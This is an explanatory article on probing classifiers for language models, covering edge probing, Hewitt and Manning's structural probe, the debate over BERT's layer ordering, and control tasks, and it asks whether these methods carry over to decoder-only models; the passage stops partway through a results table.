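# Probing classifiers for language models, and whether the method carries over from encoders to decoder-only models

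## What is a probing classifier, and what would it mean for the method to transfer?

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small supervised model that researchers train on the internal states of a language model to predict a property of the text. The property may be grammatical, such as a word's part of speech, or it may concern people, such as the writer's age. The language model itself stays fixed. When the probe predicts well on text it was not trained on, researchers usually conclude that the language model's internal states carry information about the property.

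Most of what probes have established about grammar concerns encoders, a family of language models whose best-known member is BERT, released by Google in 2018. Today's chatbots run on a different family, the decoder-only models, which include GPT and Llama. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on what language models encode about syntax. Of the studies reviewed, 59% examined only models of BERT's type, 28% examined only models of GPT's type, and 13% compared the two. BERT and its variants supplied 58% of the individual results. These counts cover every method of analysis, not just probing, but they show how much more evidence there is on encoders. Whether probing carries over to decoder-only models is an open question, and the answer depends on what "carries over" means.

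### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually form one token each, and rarer words form several. For example, GPT-3's tokenizer splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics" (Millière, 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). BERT's vocabulary has 30,000 tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and adds information about the token's position.

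These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which takes in and puts out one vector per token. Inside each layer, a mechanism called self-attention mixes information between positions. For each token, it computes a weight for each of the other tokens and adds up their contributions in proportion to those weights. When the model predicts a verb, for instance, the weight on the verb's subject may be high even if the subject is far back in the sentence. The vector that a model computes for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT, has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers, so a ten-token sentence produces 120 hidden states.

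Older methods represented each word with a single vector, whatever the sentence. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (Li, 2022) gives the example of "bear", whose unrelated noun and verb senses shared one vector. A hidden state depends on the surrounding words, so it can differ between "the bear slept" and "they bear the cost", which makes it a plausible place to look for grammatical information.

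In an encoder, each token's hidden state can draw on the tokens to its left and right, while in a decoder-only model it can draw only on its own token and those before it. A causal mask enforces this restriction. Self-attention computes a raw score for each pair of positions and converts the scores into weights that sum to one; the mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, described the encoder and decoder as two halves of one system. Later models often kept only one half, but the names "encoder" and "decoder" remained in use.

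The mask can make it impossible for a probe to identify a word's part of speech from that word's hidden state. Suppose "Bark" is a single token in the sentences "Bark peels from old trees" and "Bark at the postman". It is a noun in the first and a verb in the second. An encoder can give the two occurrences different hidden states because it also attends to the words that follow. A decoder-only model attends only to the token itself and earlier ones. Since nothing precedes "Bark" in either sentence, its two hidden states are identical at every layer, and no probe on that token alone, however powerful, could tag both correctly.

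The training tasks differ to match. A decoder-only model learns to predict the next token from the tokens so far. That task makes no sense for a model with access to both sides, which could simply copy the answer. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, therefore selected 15% of the tokens in each passage at random, replaced most of these with a mask symbol, and trained the model to recover the originals. (The mask symbol hides a word from the whole model. It has nothing to do with the causal mask beyond the name.)

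The two kinds of model can otherwise be very similar. Devlin and colleagues chose the size of BERT-base to match the first GPT, and describe the two architectures as nearly identical except for the attention mask. *Machine Reading Comprehension* (2019), a literature review, lists both with 12 layers and a hidden size of 768. The models also differ in training task and training text, so a gap between them is not necessarily due to the mask.

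### How to fit and score a probe

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the standard definition. Let *f* be the language model and *f*ₗ(*x*) its hidden states at layer *l* for an input *x*. A probe *g* is a classifier that maps *f*ₗ(*x*) to a label *z*. To build one, a researcher runs a probing dataset of labeled texts through the frozen model, records the hidden states at one layer, fits *g* on some of the examples, and scores it on the rest.

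The simplest choice of *g* is a linear probe. For a hidden state *h*, it computes

softmax(*Wh* + *b*)

where *W* is a table of weights with one row per label, *b* holds one extra number per label, and softmax is the function that turns a list of scores into probabilities. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, wrote it in this form. Fitting the probe means adjusting *W* and *b* so that the correct labels receive high probability. The problem is convex, which means that there are no inferior solutions for the fitting procedure to get stuck in. No adjustment reaches the language model.

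Suppose the task is part-of-speech tagging with the 17 tags of Universal Dependencies, a widely used scheme for annotating grammar. With hidden states of 768 numbers, *W* has 768 × 17 = 13,056 entries and *b* has 17, so the probe has 13,073 weights, compared with about 110 million in BERT-base.

To tag "bark" in "The dogs bark at night", the researcher first runs the sentence through the tokenizer and the model, which computes hidden states for every token at every layer. If the researcher is probing layer 8, the probe's input is the 768 numbers that represent "bark" there. The probe multiplies them by each row of *W* and adds *b*, which gives 17 scores. If the score is 5 for "verb", 2 for "noun" and 0 for every other tag, softmax converts these into probabilities of about 87% for "verb", 4% for "noun" and 0.6% for each remaining tag, so the probe predicts "verb". During fitting, the researcher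 compares this output with the correct label and adjusts the probe's weights. During testing, the researcher only records whether the prediction was correct.

The probe has to be tested on held-out examples, which were not used to train it. With thirteen thousand weights, it can fit many accidental patterns in the training data, and these would raise its score on that data. Researchers usually set aside two portions, a development set for choices such as which settings to keep, and a test set for the final score.

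The usual alternative to a linear probe is a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with one hidden layer. It computes softmax(*W*₂ σ(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁) + *b*₂), where σ is a simple nonlinear function, for example one that replaces negative numbers with zero. With 100 hidden units, the tagging probe would have 78,617 weights, six times as many as the linear version. A linear probe adds up evidence from the numbers in *h*, while an MLP can also use patterns in which one number matters only when another is high. But a probe that can compute more may compute the property itself instead of finding it already encoded in *h*. Control tasks, which replace the real labels with random but consistent ones, are one way to detect this.

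Probing studies often report accuracy or F1. Accuracy is the share of held-out examples that the probe labels correctly, and it can be misleading when one label is rare. If 50 of 1,000 test words are adverbs, a probe that never outputs "adverb" could still reach 95% accuracy, but its F1 on adverbs would be zero. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, which here is the share of the probe's "adverb" labels that are correct, and recall, the share of actual adverbs that it labels as such. If a probe labels 40 words as adverbs and is right about 30 of them, its precision is 30/40, or 0.75, and its recall is 30/50, or 0.60. Its F1 is then 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), or about 0.67. Studies with many labels often average F1 across them.

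### Where the method came from

Belinkov traces the approach to two 2015 papers that trained classifiers on the older, context-free word vectors. Within a couple of years, several groups had extended it to networks that process whole sentences. They all gave much the same reason, which was that these networks performed well but nobody knew what information their vectors contained.

In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) trained classifiers to predict some of the most basic properties of a sentence from a single vector summarising it: its length, whether it contained a given word, and which of two words came first. They used 200,000 Wikipedia sentences, 150,000 of them for training. For length, always choosing the most common of the eight possible answers would score 20.1%. Classifiers trained on vectors from a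 recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time, scored between 82% and 87%.

The more instructive result came from classifiers that predicted a sentence's length from a simpler representation, the average of its word vectors. They scored between 45% and 65%, even though averaging would seem to erase length. The explanation is mostly statistical. The average tends to be closer to zero when a sentence has more words, so a classifier can infer length from its size. Nobody designed the vectors to hold this information, and a probe's success in finding it doesn't show whether any system uses it.

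The word "probe" comes from work on images. Alain and Bengio compared their linear classifiers to thermometers placed at many points in a network, which take readings without influencing what they measure. In ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, the error of a linear probe fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. Later layers cannot contain more information about the image, since they are computed from earlier ones, but a linear classifier can extract the information from them more easily. So a low score at some layer does not show that the information is missing there, because it may be present in a form that the probe cannot extract.

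Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, used probing to study how a network computes its answers. They trained small recurrent networks to solve nested sums spelled out in words, then tested the best network for two possible strategies, which were solving each bracket separately before combining the results and keeping a running total. The two strategies produce different intermediate values. Just after the 3 in 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7), the bracket strategy holds −1 and the running total is 6. The researchers trained "diagnostic classifiers" to predict each strategy's values from the hidden states, and kept them linear so that they would read out a value rather than do the arithmetic themselves. Predictions for the running total correlated with the true values at 0.95,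 against 0.52 for the bracket strategy. Because the classifiers did badly on sums with the brackets nested to the right, the researchers concluded only that the network roughly approximates a running total.

### Why not ask the model?

Researchers have little choice of method with BERT, because it is trained to fill in masked words, not to hold a conversation. They can ask a decoder-only model the question in plain English, but the results have been uneven. Millière describes a study in which Dentella and colleagues asked versions of GPT-3 whether sentences were grammatical. Accuracy was above chance but low, answers to the same item varied, and the models tended to answer "yes". Hu and colleagues then paired each of the same sentences with a version of the opposite grammaticality and compared the probabilities that language models assigned to the two. Performance was at or near the ceiling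 on most of the grammatical phenomena.

GPT-3 is an old model, and newer ones may well answer such questions better, but the difficulty would remain. To answer correctly, a model needs both some sensitivity to grammar and an understanding of the word "grammatical", and a wrong answer does not show which was lacking. An answer is also only the end of the computation, so it cannot show whether the relevant information was available at layer 3 or only at layer 11, or whether the model held information that never reached the output. A probe can address these questions, but it cannot show that the model uses the information the probe finds. To test that, researchers have to alter the hidden states and see how the output changes.

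### Three things that "probing transfers" can mean

The claim that probing transfers to decoder-only models could mean that the procedure runs on them, that the safeguards still work, or that the findings recur. The sections below assess these separately because evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

The least demanding claim is that the procedure runs on a decoder. The formula softmax(*Wh* + *b*) has no term for a mask, and the tagging probe with 13,073 weights would fit the first GPT unchanged. There is also precedent in the recurrent networks that Hupkes and colleagues studied, which read their input from left to right, so their hidden states, like a decoder's, depended only on the input read so far. The practical difficulty is choosing which hidden state to probe. BERT puts a special token at the start of every input and uses its final hidden state to represent the whole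 sequence. Under a causal mask, a token in that position could not use any information from the tokens after it.

The safeguards are the checks, such as control tasks, that researchers built to catch misleading scores. They transfer if they can still detect when a probe on a decoder scores well for the wrong reasons. Being able to run the probe on a decoder does not guarantee this. A check can also depend on the kind of property under study. Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. If probes on decoders mostly target whole texts, control tasks, the best-known safeguard, may be of little use. It has not helped that probing studies became much rarer in recent years, as Graichen and colleagues found, while decoder-only models came to dominate the research. Probing declined perhaps because the method's limitations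 had become better known.

Whether the findings recur is more a question about the models than about the method. If a probe located part-of-speech information in the early layers of BERT and in the middle layers of GPT-2, it may have worked correctly on both, since the models may represent that information in different layers. Matching results can also be misleading, because two probes that had both memorised which words are usually nouns would get similarly high scores on an encoder and a decoder. The finding would seem to have transferred, though neither score would have much to do with the model.

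## What did probes find in BERT, and how were those probes built?

Two probe designs from 2019 set the pattern for much of the later work on BERT. Edge probing puts many linguistic tasks into the same classification format, so researchers can compare results on tasks as different as tagging a word and working out what a pronoun refers to. The structural probe tests whether distances between hidden states match distances between words in a sentence's grammatical tree. Both found a good deal of grammar in BERT. Researchers also came to accept that simple features sit in the early layers, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top, though the evidence for this ordering is weaker than the evidence that BERT encodes grammar.

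### Edge probing

A tagging probe takes one hidden state and returns one tag, so it does not suit questions about a phrase, which covers several tokens, or about the relation between two phrases. In *What Do You Learn from Context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) instead gave their probe one or two spans, which are stretches of consecutive tokens, and trained it to predict a label. In the sentence "The important thing about Disney is that it is a global brand", the probe should predict "verb phrase" for the span "is a global brand" and "organization" for "Disney". Given both "Disney" and "it", it should predict that the two refer to the same thing. The method is called edge probing because a label on a pair of spans is like a labeled link, or edge, in a graph.

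Once the frozen model has computed its hidden states, the probe works in three steps:

1. For each token, the probe adds up the hidden states from all layers, using one weight per layer. It learns these weights separately for each task.
2. Within each span, the probe pools the tokens' vectors into one, again with learned weights.
3. An MLP takes the span vector, or the two span vectors joined end to end, and outputs a separate yes-or-no probability for each possible label.

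The probe pools only the hidden states within each span. To predict whether "Disney" and "it" refer to the same thing, the probe receives only the hidden states of those two words, so any information about the rest of the sentence must come through them. The researchers also supply the correct spans, so the scores are not comparable with those of a parser, which has to find the phrases before it can label them.

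To measure what context contributes, Tenney and colleagues trained the same probe on BERT's input vectors, which represent each token without its neighbors. The table gives F1 scores for BERT-base on most of their tasks.

| Task | What the probe predicts | Input vectors only | With BERT's layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | a word's tag, such as noun | 88.4 | 96.7 |
| Constituents | the type of a phrase, such as verb phrase | 68.4 | 86.7 |
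| Dependencies | the grammatical relation between two words, such as subject | 80.1 | 95.1 |
| Entities | what kind of thing a name refers to | 90.9 | 96.2 |
| Semantic roles | the part a phrase plays in an event, such as agent | 75.4 | 91.3 |
| Coreference | whether two expressions refer to the same thing | 74.9 | 90.2 |
| Proto-roles | properties of a participant, such as awareness | 79.2 | 86.1 |
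| Relations | a real-world relation, such as cause and effect | 57.4 | 82.0 |
| Winograd coreference | what a pronoun refers to when grammar leaves it open | 54.3 | 54.9 |

The left-hand scores are already high for some tasks. Most words have one usual part of speech, so a probe can tag them well without context. The gain from context is therefore more informative than the final score.

Tenney and colleagues tested four models and concluded that context helped mostly with syntax and much less with meaning. BERT's results are more mixed. Context added 18 points on constituents and 15 on dependencies, but only 7 on proto-roles and less than the margin of error on the Winograd sentences, which require some reasoning about the situation. However, it also added 15 points on ordinary coreference and 25 on relations, both of which concern meaning. The coreference gain is harder to explain, but the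 relations gain may owe a lot to keywords, since a sentence containing "caused" probably describes a cause and an effect. When the researchers added an unordered list of the sentence's words to the input vectors, they recovered more than 70% of the relations gain shown by ELMo, an older model built from recurrent networks that read the sentence in both directions.

Much of the helpful context was also nearby. In another test on ELMo, the researchers let the probe combine each word's input vector with those of the two words on either side. On average across tasks, this closed 79% of the gap between the input vectors alone and the full model. They did not repeat the test on BERT, so it is unclear how much of BERT's advantage came from more distant words.

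One of the four models was the first GPT, a decoder-only model, so edge probing has included a decoder from the start. GPT averaged 84.4 across the tasks, compared with 86.3 for BERT-base.

### The structural probe

In the dependency task above, the researcher gives the probe two grammatically linked words, and the probe names the link. A high score therefore doesn't show that a probe could find the links themselves from the hidden states. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) tested whether a probe could recover the whole tree.

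A dependency tree links each word to the word it depends on, up to a root, which is usually the main verb. Words next to each other in a sentence may be far apart in the tree. Stanford NLP's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", where "store" comes right before "was" but the chef was out of food, not the store. The distance between two words in the tree is the number of links on the path between them. If we know this distance for every pair of words, we know the tree, because the linked pairs are exactly those at distance 1.

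Hewitt and Manning's hypothesis was that hidden states encode these distances geometrically. A hidden state has to carry plenty of information besides syntax, so the distances need only appear in some part of it. The probe looks for that part by learning a matrix *B*, which converts a hidden state of *m* numbers into a vector of *k* numbers. Its prediction for the distance between words *i* and *j* is the squared length

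‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖²

where *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ are the two hidden states. For a sentence of *n* words, the error is

(1/*n*²) Σᵢⱼ | *d*(*i*, *j*) − ‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖² |

where *d*(*i*, *j*) is the true distance in the tree. Training adjusts *B* to make the total error over all training sentences as small as possible. The same *B* has to serve every sentence.

Consider "Dogs chased the cats". The tree has three links: dogs–chased, chased–cats and cats–the. The path from "dogs" to "the" runs through "chased" and "cats", so their distance is 3. Suppose that *B* converts the four hidden states into these vectors:

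- dogs: (1, 0, 0)
- chased: (0, 0, 0)
- cats: (0, 1, 0)
- the: (0, 1, 1)

The difference between "dogs" and "the" is (1, −1, −1), and its squared length is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, as it should be. The difference between "chased" and "the" is (0, −1, −1), with squared length 2, also correct. The other four pairs are correct too. Squaring is convenient because each link can have its own direction, and squared lengths in perpendicular directions add up, just as links on a path do. Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better than plain ones, though they left the reason open.

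A real probe gets the distances only roughly right, so we need to turn its predictions into a tree. Suppose a less accurate *B* gave the following distances.

| Pair | True distance | Predicted distance |
|---|---|---|
| the–cats | 1 | 0.9 |
| dogs–chased | 1 | 1.2 |
| chased–the | 2 | 1.4 |
| chased–cats | 1 | 1.6 |
| dogs–cats | 2 | 2.1 |
| dogs–the | 3 | 2.7 |

The researcher computes the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. The researcher can find it by adding links from shortest to longest, skipping any that would join words already connected. The first two links are the–cats and dogs–chased, both correct. The next shortest, chased–the, joins the two pairs and completes the tree, but it is wrong because "chased" should link to "cats". The probe has found two of the three true links, so its undirected unlabeled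 attachment score (UUAS) is 2/3, or 67%. The score ignores which word depends on which ("undirected") and the type of relation ("unlabeled").

Linking each word to the next would also have scored 67% here. It is easy to get most of a short sentence right by accident, so a probe's score should be compared with baselines. Hewitt and Manning scored several baselines on the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text that linguists have annotated with grammatical structure.

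| What supplied the tree or the vectors | UUAS (%) |
|---|---|
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8 |
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9 |
| Averages of ELMo's word vectors, weighted towards nearby words | 51.7 |
| ELMo's word vectors passed through an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 |

The untrained recurrent layer is the most demanding baseline. It mixes information between words but has learned nothing about English. The probe still recovered about 60% of the links from it, mostly by linking neighboring words, with a few simple exceptions. The probe recovered nearly 23 percentage points more from BERT-large, though it missed more than one link in six. Something BERT learned in training must account for the difference.

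Hewitt and Manning trained a second matrix to recover the direction of the links. Its output, ‖*Bh*‖², approximated a word's depth in the tree, which is its number of links from the root. When two words are linked, the deeper one depends on the other. At layer 16 of BERT-large, this probe identified the root correctly in 90.1% of sentences, compared with 64.4% for the untrained recurrent layer.

They also varied *k*, the number of dimensions that *B* keeps. UUAS stopped improving at 64 or 128, even though BERT-large's hidden states have 1,024 dimensions, so the information the probe uses takes up a fairly small part of the space. That a small *B* is enough also makes the result more convincing, because a smaller matrix is less able to learn the task by itself. A full-sized *B* has over a million entries, about 80 times as many weights as the linear tagging probe described earlier.

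Hewitt and Manning expected that a deep neural network probe would parse more accurately than theirs. They chose a restricted probe because it tests the precise claim that one linear transformation makes squared distances between word vectors match tree distances across all sentences.

### The layers as a pipeline

The best trees came from layer 7 of 12 in BERT-base, and from layers 15 and 16 of 24 in BERT-large. Other researchers asked whether different kinds of information peak at different depths. Some older language software worked as a pipeline that tagged the words, then parsed the sentence, then identified names, and so on up to coreference, with each stage using the output of earlier ones. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) argued in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* that BERT's layers follow a similar order.

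They applied edge probing to BERT-large and summarized each task with two numbers. The first, the center of gravity, comes from the layer weights that the probe learns in step 1 above. If *s*ₗ is the weight on layer *l*, and the weights sum to 1, then

center of gravity = Σₗ *l* × *s*ₗ

Suppose a model has three layers plus its input vectors, which count as layer 0, and the weights on layers 0 to 3 are 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1. The center of gravity is 0 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.7. A higher value means the probe drew more on later layers.

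The other number, the expected layer, measures how far up the network a probe needs to go to get the answer right. The researchers trained one probe on layer 0 alone, another on layers 0 and 1, another on layers 0 to 2, and so on. If Δₗ is the improvement in F1 from adding layer *l*, then

expected layer = Σₗ (*l* × Δₗ) / Σₗ Δₗ

with both sums starting at layer 1. If F1 rises from 70 at layer 0 to 82, 88 and 90, the improvements are 12, 6 and 2, and the expected layer is (1 × 12 + 2 × 6 + 3 × 2) / 20 = 1.5. Leaving out layer 0 removes the examples that a probe can solve from the input vectors alone. This matters a good deal for part-of-speech tagging, where 89% of tags were correct at layer 0.

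Tenney and colleagues reported that parts of speech came first on both measures, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. But the two measures gave different depths for the information. For many tasks the biggest improvements came in layers 1 to 7, while the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. They thought shallow cues were enough for most examples and only the harder ones needed the later layers. BERT-base showed the same general order, with each task at about the same depth relative to the top of the network.

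Individual sentences did not always follow the pipeline. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes on BERT-base's early layers labeled "toronto" as a place. On a conference poster for the study, Tenney and colleagues reported that the label changed to "organization", meaning the sports team, in layers 3 to 7. By layer 2 or 3, the semantic-role probe had already identified "toronto" as the thing being smoked. A strict pipeline would determine what kind of thing "toronto" was before assigning its role. The researchers therefore claimed only that the order held on average.

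*What does BERT learn about the structure of language?* (Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah, 2019) is the source of the familiar summary that BERT captures surface features in its bottom layers, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. The researchers probed each layer of BERT-base separately on ten sentence-level tasks, using the hidden state of the special token at the start of the input. The table gives the best layer for each task and the researchers' classification of the tasks.

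| Task | Type | Best layer | Accuracy there (%) | Accuracy at layer 12 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | surface | 3 | 96.2 | 69.5 |
| Which word the sentence contains | surface | 4 | 69.8 | 49.1 |
| Depth of the syntactic tree | syntactic | 6 | 41.3 | 34.7 |
| Top-level phrases in the tree | syntactic | 7 | 84.1 | 76.5 |
| Whether two adjacent words are swapped | syntactic | 9 | 87.0 | 86.4 |
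| Number of the subject | semantic | 6 | 88.1 | 84.0 |
| Number of the object | semantic | 7 | 82.2 | 78.7 |
| Tense | semantic | 9 | 90.0 | 89.5 |
| Whether two joined clauses are swapped | semantic | 9 | 78.7 | 74.9 |
| Whether a noun or verb has been replaced | semantic | 12 | 65.2 | 65.2 |

The surface tasks peak first, but the syntactic and semantic tasks peak at similar layers. The three syntactic tasks peak at layers 6, 7 and 9, and four of the five semantic tasks peak at layers 6, 7, 9 and 9. The fifth semantic task, the replaced-word task, peaks at the top.

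### How much of the layer ordering survives?

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, tested this observation statistically. They used Kendall's τ to compare the ranking of tasks by best layer in Jawahar and colleagues' results with the order surface, syntactic, semantic. Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings match perfectly and around 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.596 over all ten tasks and 0.269 without the two surface tasks. When they gave each task its own layer, chosen to maximize combined accuracy, τ for the syntactic and semantic tasks was 0.049.

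The best layer is sometimes close to arbitrary as well. Accuracy on tense stays between 89.7% and 90.0% from layer 6 to layer 11, so a tiny change in the data could move the peak by several layers. It is also debatable whether tense and subject number are semantic, and Niu and colleagues agreed with a reviewer that they arguably belong to grammar. These ten tasks therefore provide very little evidence that semantics comes after syntax.

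The results of Tenney and colleagues fared better, but only on one of their two measures, the expected layer. Across the eight tasks, the expected layer correlated very strongly with pipeline order (*r* = 0.933, *p* = 0.0005), while center of gravity correlated weakly (*r* = 0.319, *p* = 0.44).

Niu and colleagues nevertheless thought the expected layer misleading, because it doesn't distinguish tasks solved late from tasks solved gradually. If all 24 layers of BERT-large improved the score on some task equally, its expected layer would be 12.5. Most tasks improve mainly in the first few layers, so this one would look late by comparison, even though its improvement was evenly spread. Improvements on the semantic tasks in the study do tend to be more spread out, and pipeline order correlated nearly as strongly with how concentrated the improvements were (*r* = −0.869). In six of the eight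 tasks, the largest single improvement came at layer 1. So the data fit a pipeline, but they also fit a network in which syntactic and semantic information build up in parallel, with the semantic part building up more gradually.

This seems to weaken the pipeline claim without refuting it. Niu and colleagues also objected to averaging layer numbers at all, arguing that layers are ranks rather than quantities. That objection is less persuasive, because an average depth reasonably describes where improvements occur, as long as nobody reads it as the place where a task is solved.

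They then built their own probe, GridLoc, which learns weights over both layers and token positions and can set them differently for each sentence. They ran it on the ten sentence tasks with 20 random starting points. The result was much the same as before, with τ at 0.503 for all the tasks and 0.134 without the surface tasks. The layer with the most weight also varied from sentence to sentence, with a standard deviation of more than two layers for tense. The weights on token positions were steadier. For tense, the weight fell on the verb in almost every layer, and for the task of identifying a word in the sentence, it fell on that word. One weakness of GridLoc is that it assumes a large learned weight marks where the information is, which researchers dispute.

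Some evidence for a rough ordering comes from a method other than probing. Li fitted a statistical model to the hidden states of ordinary sentences at each layer, then measured how unusual the hidden states of odd sentences were under that model. Grammatical errors stood out at earlier layers than errors of meaning. The method does not train a classifier to predict linguistic labels, so it avoids the problems with comparing probe scores.

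The layer at which a probe succeeds may depend more on how much context an example requires than on whether linguists class it as syntax or semantics. Jawahar and colleagues also trained probes on a purely syntactic task, predicting whether a verb should be singular or plural. When no misleading noun stood between subject and verb, the probe scored 90.9% at layer 1 and 95.7% at layer 8. With one noun of the opposite number in between, as in "the keys to the cabinet are", it scored 40.4% at layer 1 and 75.7% at layer 8.

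## Does a high score show what the model encodes, or what the probe has learned?

Suppose a researcher gives every word in the vocabulary its own random list of numbers, then trains a probe to predict parts of speech from these lists. The lists contain no grammatical information, but "dog" always has the same list, so the probe can learn from its training data that this list goes with "noun", and it can do the same for thousands of other words. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, tried this on newspaper text with 45 tags. The probe labeled about 90% of the words correctly, even though its only grammatical information came from the training labels.

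A probe can score well even on held-out text by memorizing a list of words and their tags, because most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences.

Hidden states give a probe even more to memorize, because they also carry information about the surrounding words. Hewitt and Liang (2019) argue in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a representation is lossless, meaning that someone could in principle reconstruct the text from it, then a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) points out that this condition is easy to meet, because two different sentences will almost never produce exactly the same hidden states. It also notes that an MLP with a single hidden layer can represent practically any function, though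 it may need a very large number of hidden units.

A probe's capacity is the range of patterns it can learn. With a high-capacity probe, a high score could mean that the model has organized its hidden states by part of speech, or that the probe has learned to tag words from its own training data. The two main ways to tell these apart are to train the same probe on an untrained model's hidden states and to train it on the original model's hidden states with random labels.

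### Comparing with an untrained network

An untrained network has the same architecture as the trained one but random weights. Its hidden states still reflect the context, as did those of the untrained recurrent layer in Hewitt and Manning's structural probe experiments.

Zhang and Bowman compared an untrained two-layer recurrent network, with weights drawn at random between −0.1 and 0.1, with networks trained on several tasks, including translation and language modeling. The best results came from a pair of language models, one reading left to right and the other right to left, with their hidden states concatenated. They also varied how much labeled text the probe received. The table shows part-of-speech accuracy for the untrained network and for the pair trained on 63 million sentences, each at its best layer. The lookup column shows the accuracy of giving each word its most frequent tag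 in the probe's training data.

| Share of the probe's training data | Lookup | Untrained network | Trained language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.9 |
| 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.1 |
| 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |

With all the data, training the network added only about 3 percentage points. A researcher who saw the 96.9% alone might have credited most of it to what the language models had learned. With 1% of the data, the gap grew to 20 points, and the untrained network did worse than the lookup. Presumably the trained models give similar hidden states to words with similar grammatical roles, so the probe can learn from a few labeled examples, whereas on the untrained network it has to learn many more cases separately.

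Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was identifying the neighboring words from the untrained network's hidden states and memorizing which combinations went with which tags. To test this, they trained probes to predict a nearby word from a single hidden state, choosing from about 1,000 moderately common words. The probes were more accurate on the untrained network than on any trained one. The trained networks still supported better tagging even though neighboring words were harder to recover from them, which is good evidence that they had learned something about syntax.

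In the untrained network, as in most of the trained ones, probes tagged parts of speech more accurately from the lower layer than from the upper layer. So when a probe finds part-of-speech information in lower layers, the architecture may be part of the reason. A study that ranks layers should check whether an untrained network gives the same ranking.

The baseline also needs access to the same words as the model, so a left-to-right model should be compared with an untrained left-to-right model. Zhang and Bowman used a harder task, supertagging, in which each of 1,327 possible tags describes how a word combines with the phrases around it. The untrained network, which read the sentence in both directions, scored 85.4%, while a trained language model that read only from left to right scored 84.9%. These scores don't show that the trained model had learned no syntax, because only the untrained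 network had access to the words on the right.

### How a control task works

Probing an untrained network shows how much training contributed to a score, but not how a probe reaches its score on the trained network. Hewitt and Liang tried to measure the probe's own contribution by giving it a task that has nothing to do with language. Their method relies on the distinction between word types and tokens. "They saw the saw" has four tokens but three types, because "saw" occurs twice.

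To build a control task for part-of-speech tagging, the researcher:

1. draws a random tag for each word type in the corpus, with common tags drawn more often so that the overall proportions stay about the same;
2. relabels the corpus, giving every token the random tag of its type;
3. trains a new copy of the same probe on the same hidden states, with the random tags as labels;
4. subtracts its accuracy on held-out text from the accuracy of the probe trained on the real tags.

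The result is the probe's selectivity. Suppose that the random draw gives "adverb" to "they", "preposition" to "saw" and "noun" to "the". The training sentence then has these labels:

| | They | saw | the | saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tag | pronoun | verb | determiner | noun |
| Random tag | adverb | preposition | noun | preposition |

The probe needs context to distinguish the two uses of "saw" on the real task, but not on the control task, where "saw" is always tagged as a preposition. For the control task, the probe only has to identify the word from its hidden state and output the tag it learned for that word.

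Now suppose the test sentence is "The carpenter saw the saw", and "carpenter" never occurred in the training text. "Carpenter" has a random tag too, but the probe could not work it out from the training data or from any knowledge of English. A probe that had memorized the other words' tags would get four tags out of five right, or 80%, plus whatever it gained by guessing the fifth.

This is why memorized word types set the ceiling on control accuracy. If a share *u* of the test tokens belong to new types, and the most common tag covers a share *p* of those, the best possible accuracy is

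1 − *u*(1 − *p*)

When 3% of the words are new and the most common tag covers 13% of them, the accuracy ceiling is 1 − 0.03 × 0.87, or 97.4%. Pimentel and colleagues note that a simple lookup table reaches this ceiling without learning any weights.

The control task is informative only if each word type keeps the same random tag wherever it appears. If every token had its own random tag, no probe could beat chance on held-out text, whatever its capacity. With consistent tags, a probe can memorize each word type's tag and apply it in new sentences. The control task measures this kind of memorization, which testing on held-out text alone cannot detect.

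Hewitt and Liang built a similar control for syntax. In the real task, the probe picks out the word that each word depends on. In the control task, an arbitrary rule for each word type attaches it to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. The probe again has to identify the word and recall its rule.

### What control tasks showed about common probes

Hewitt and Liang tested three probes on the first recurrent layer of ELMo: a linear probe, an MLP with one hidden layer (MLP-1) and an MLP with two (MLP-2). By default, each hidden layer had 1,000 units. The table gives each probe's accuracy on part-of-speech tagging.

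| Setting | Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| | MLP-1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
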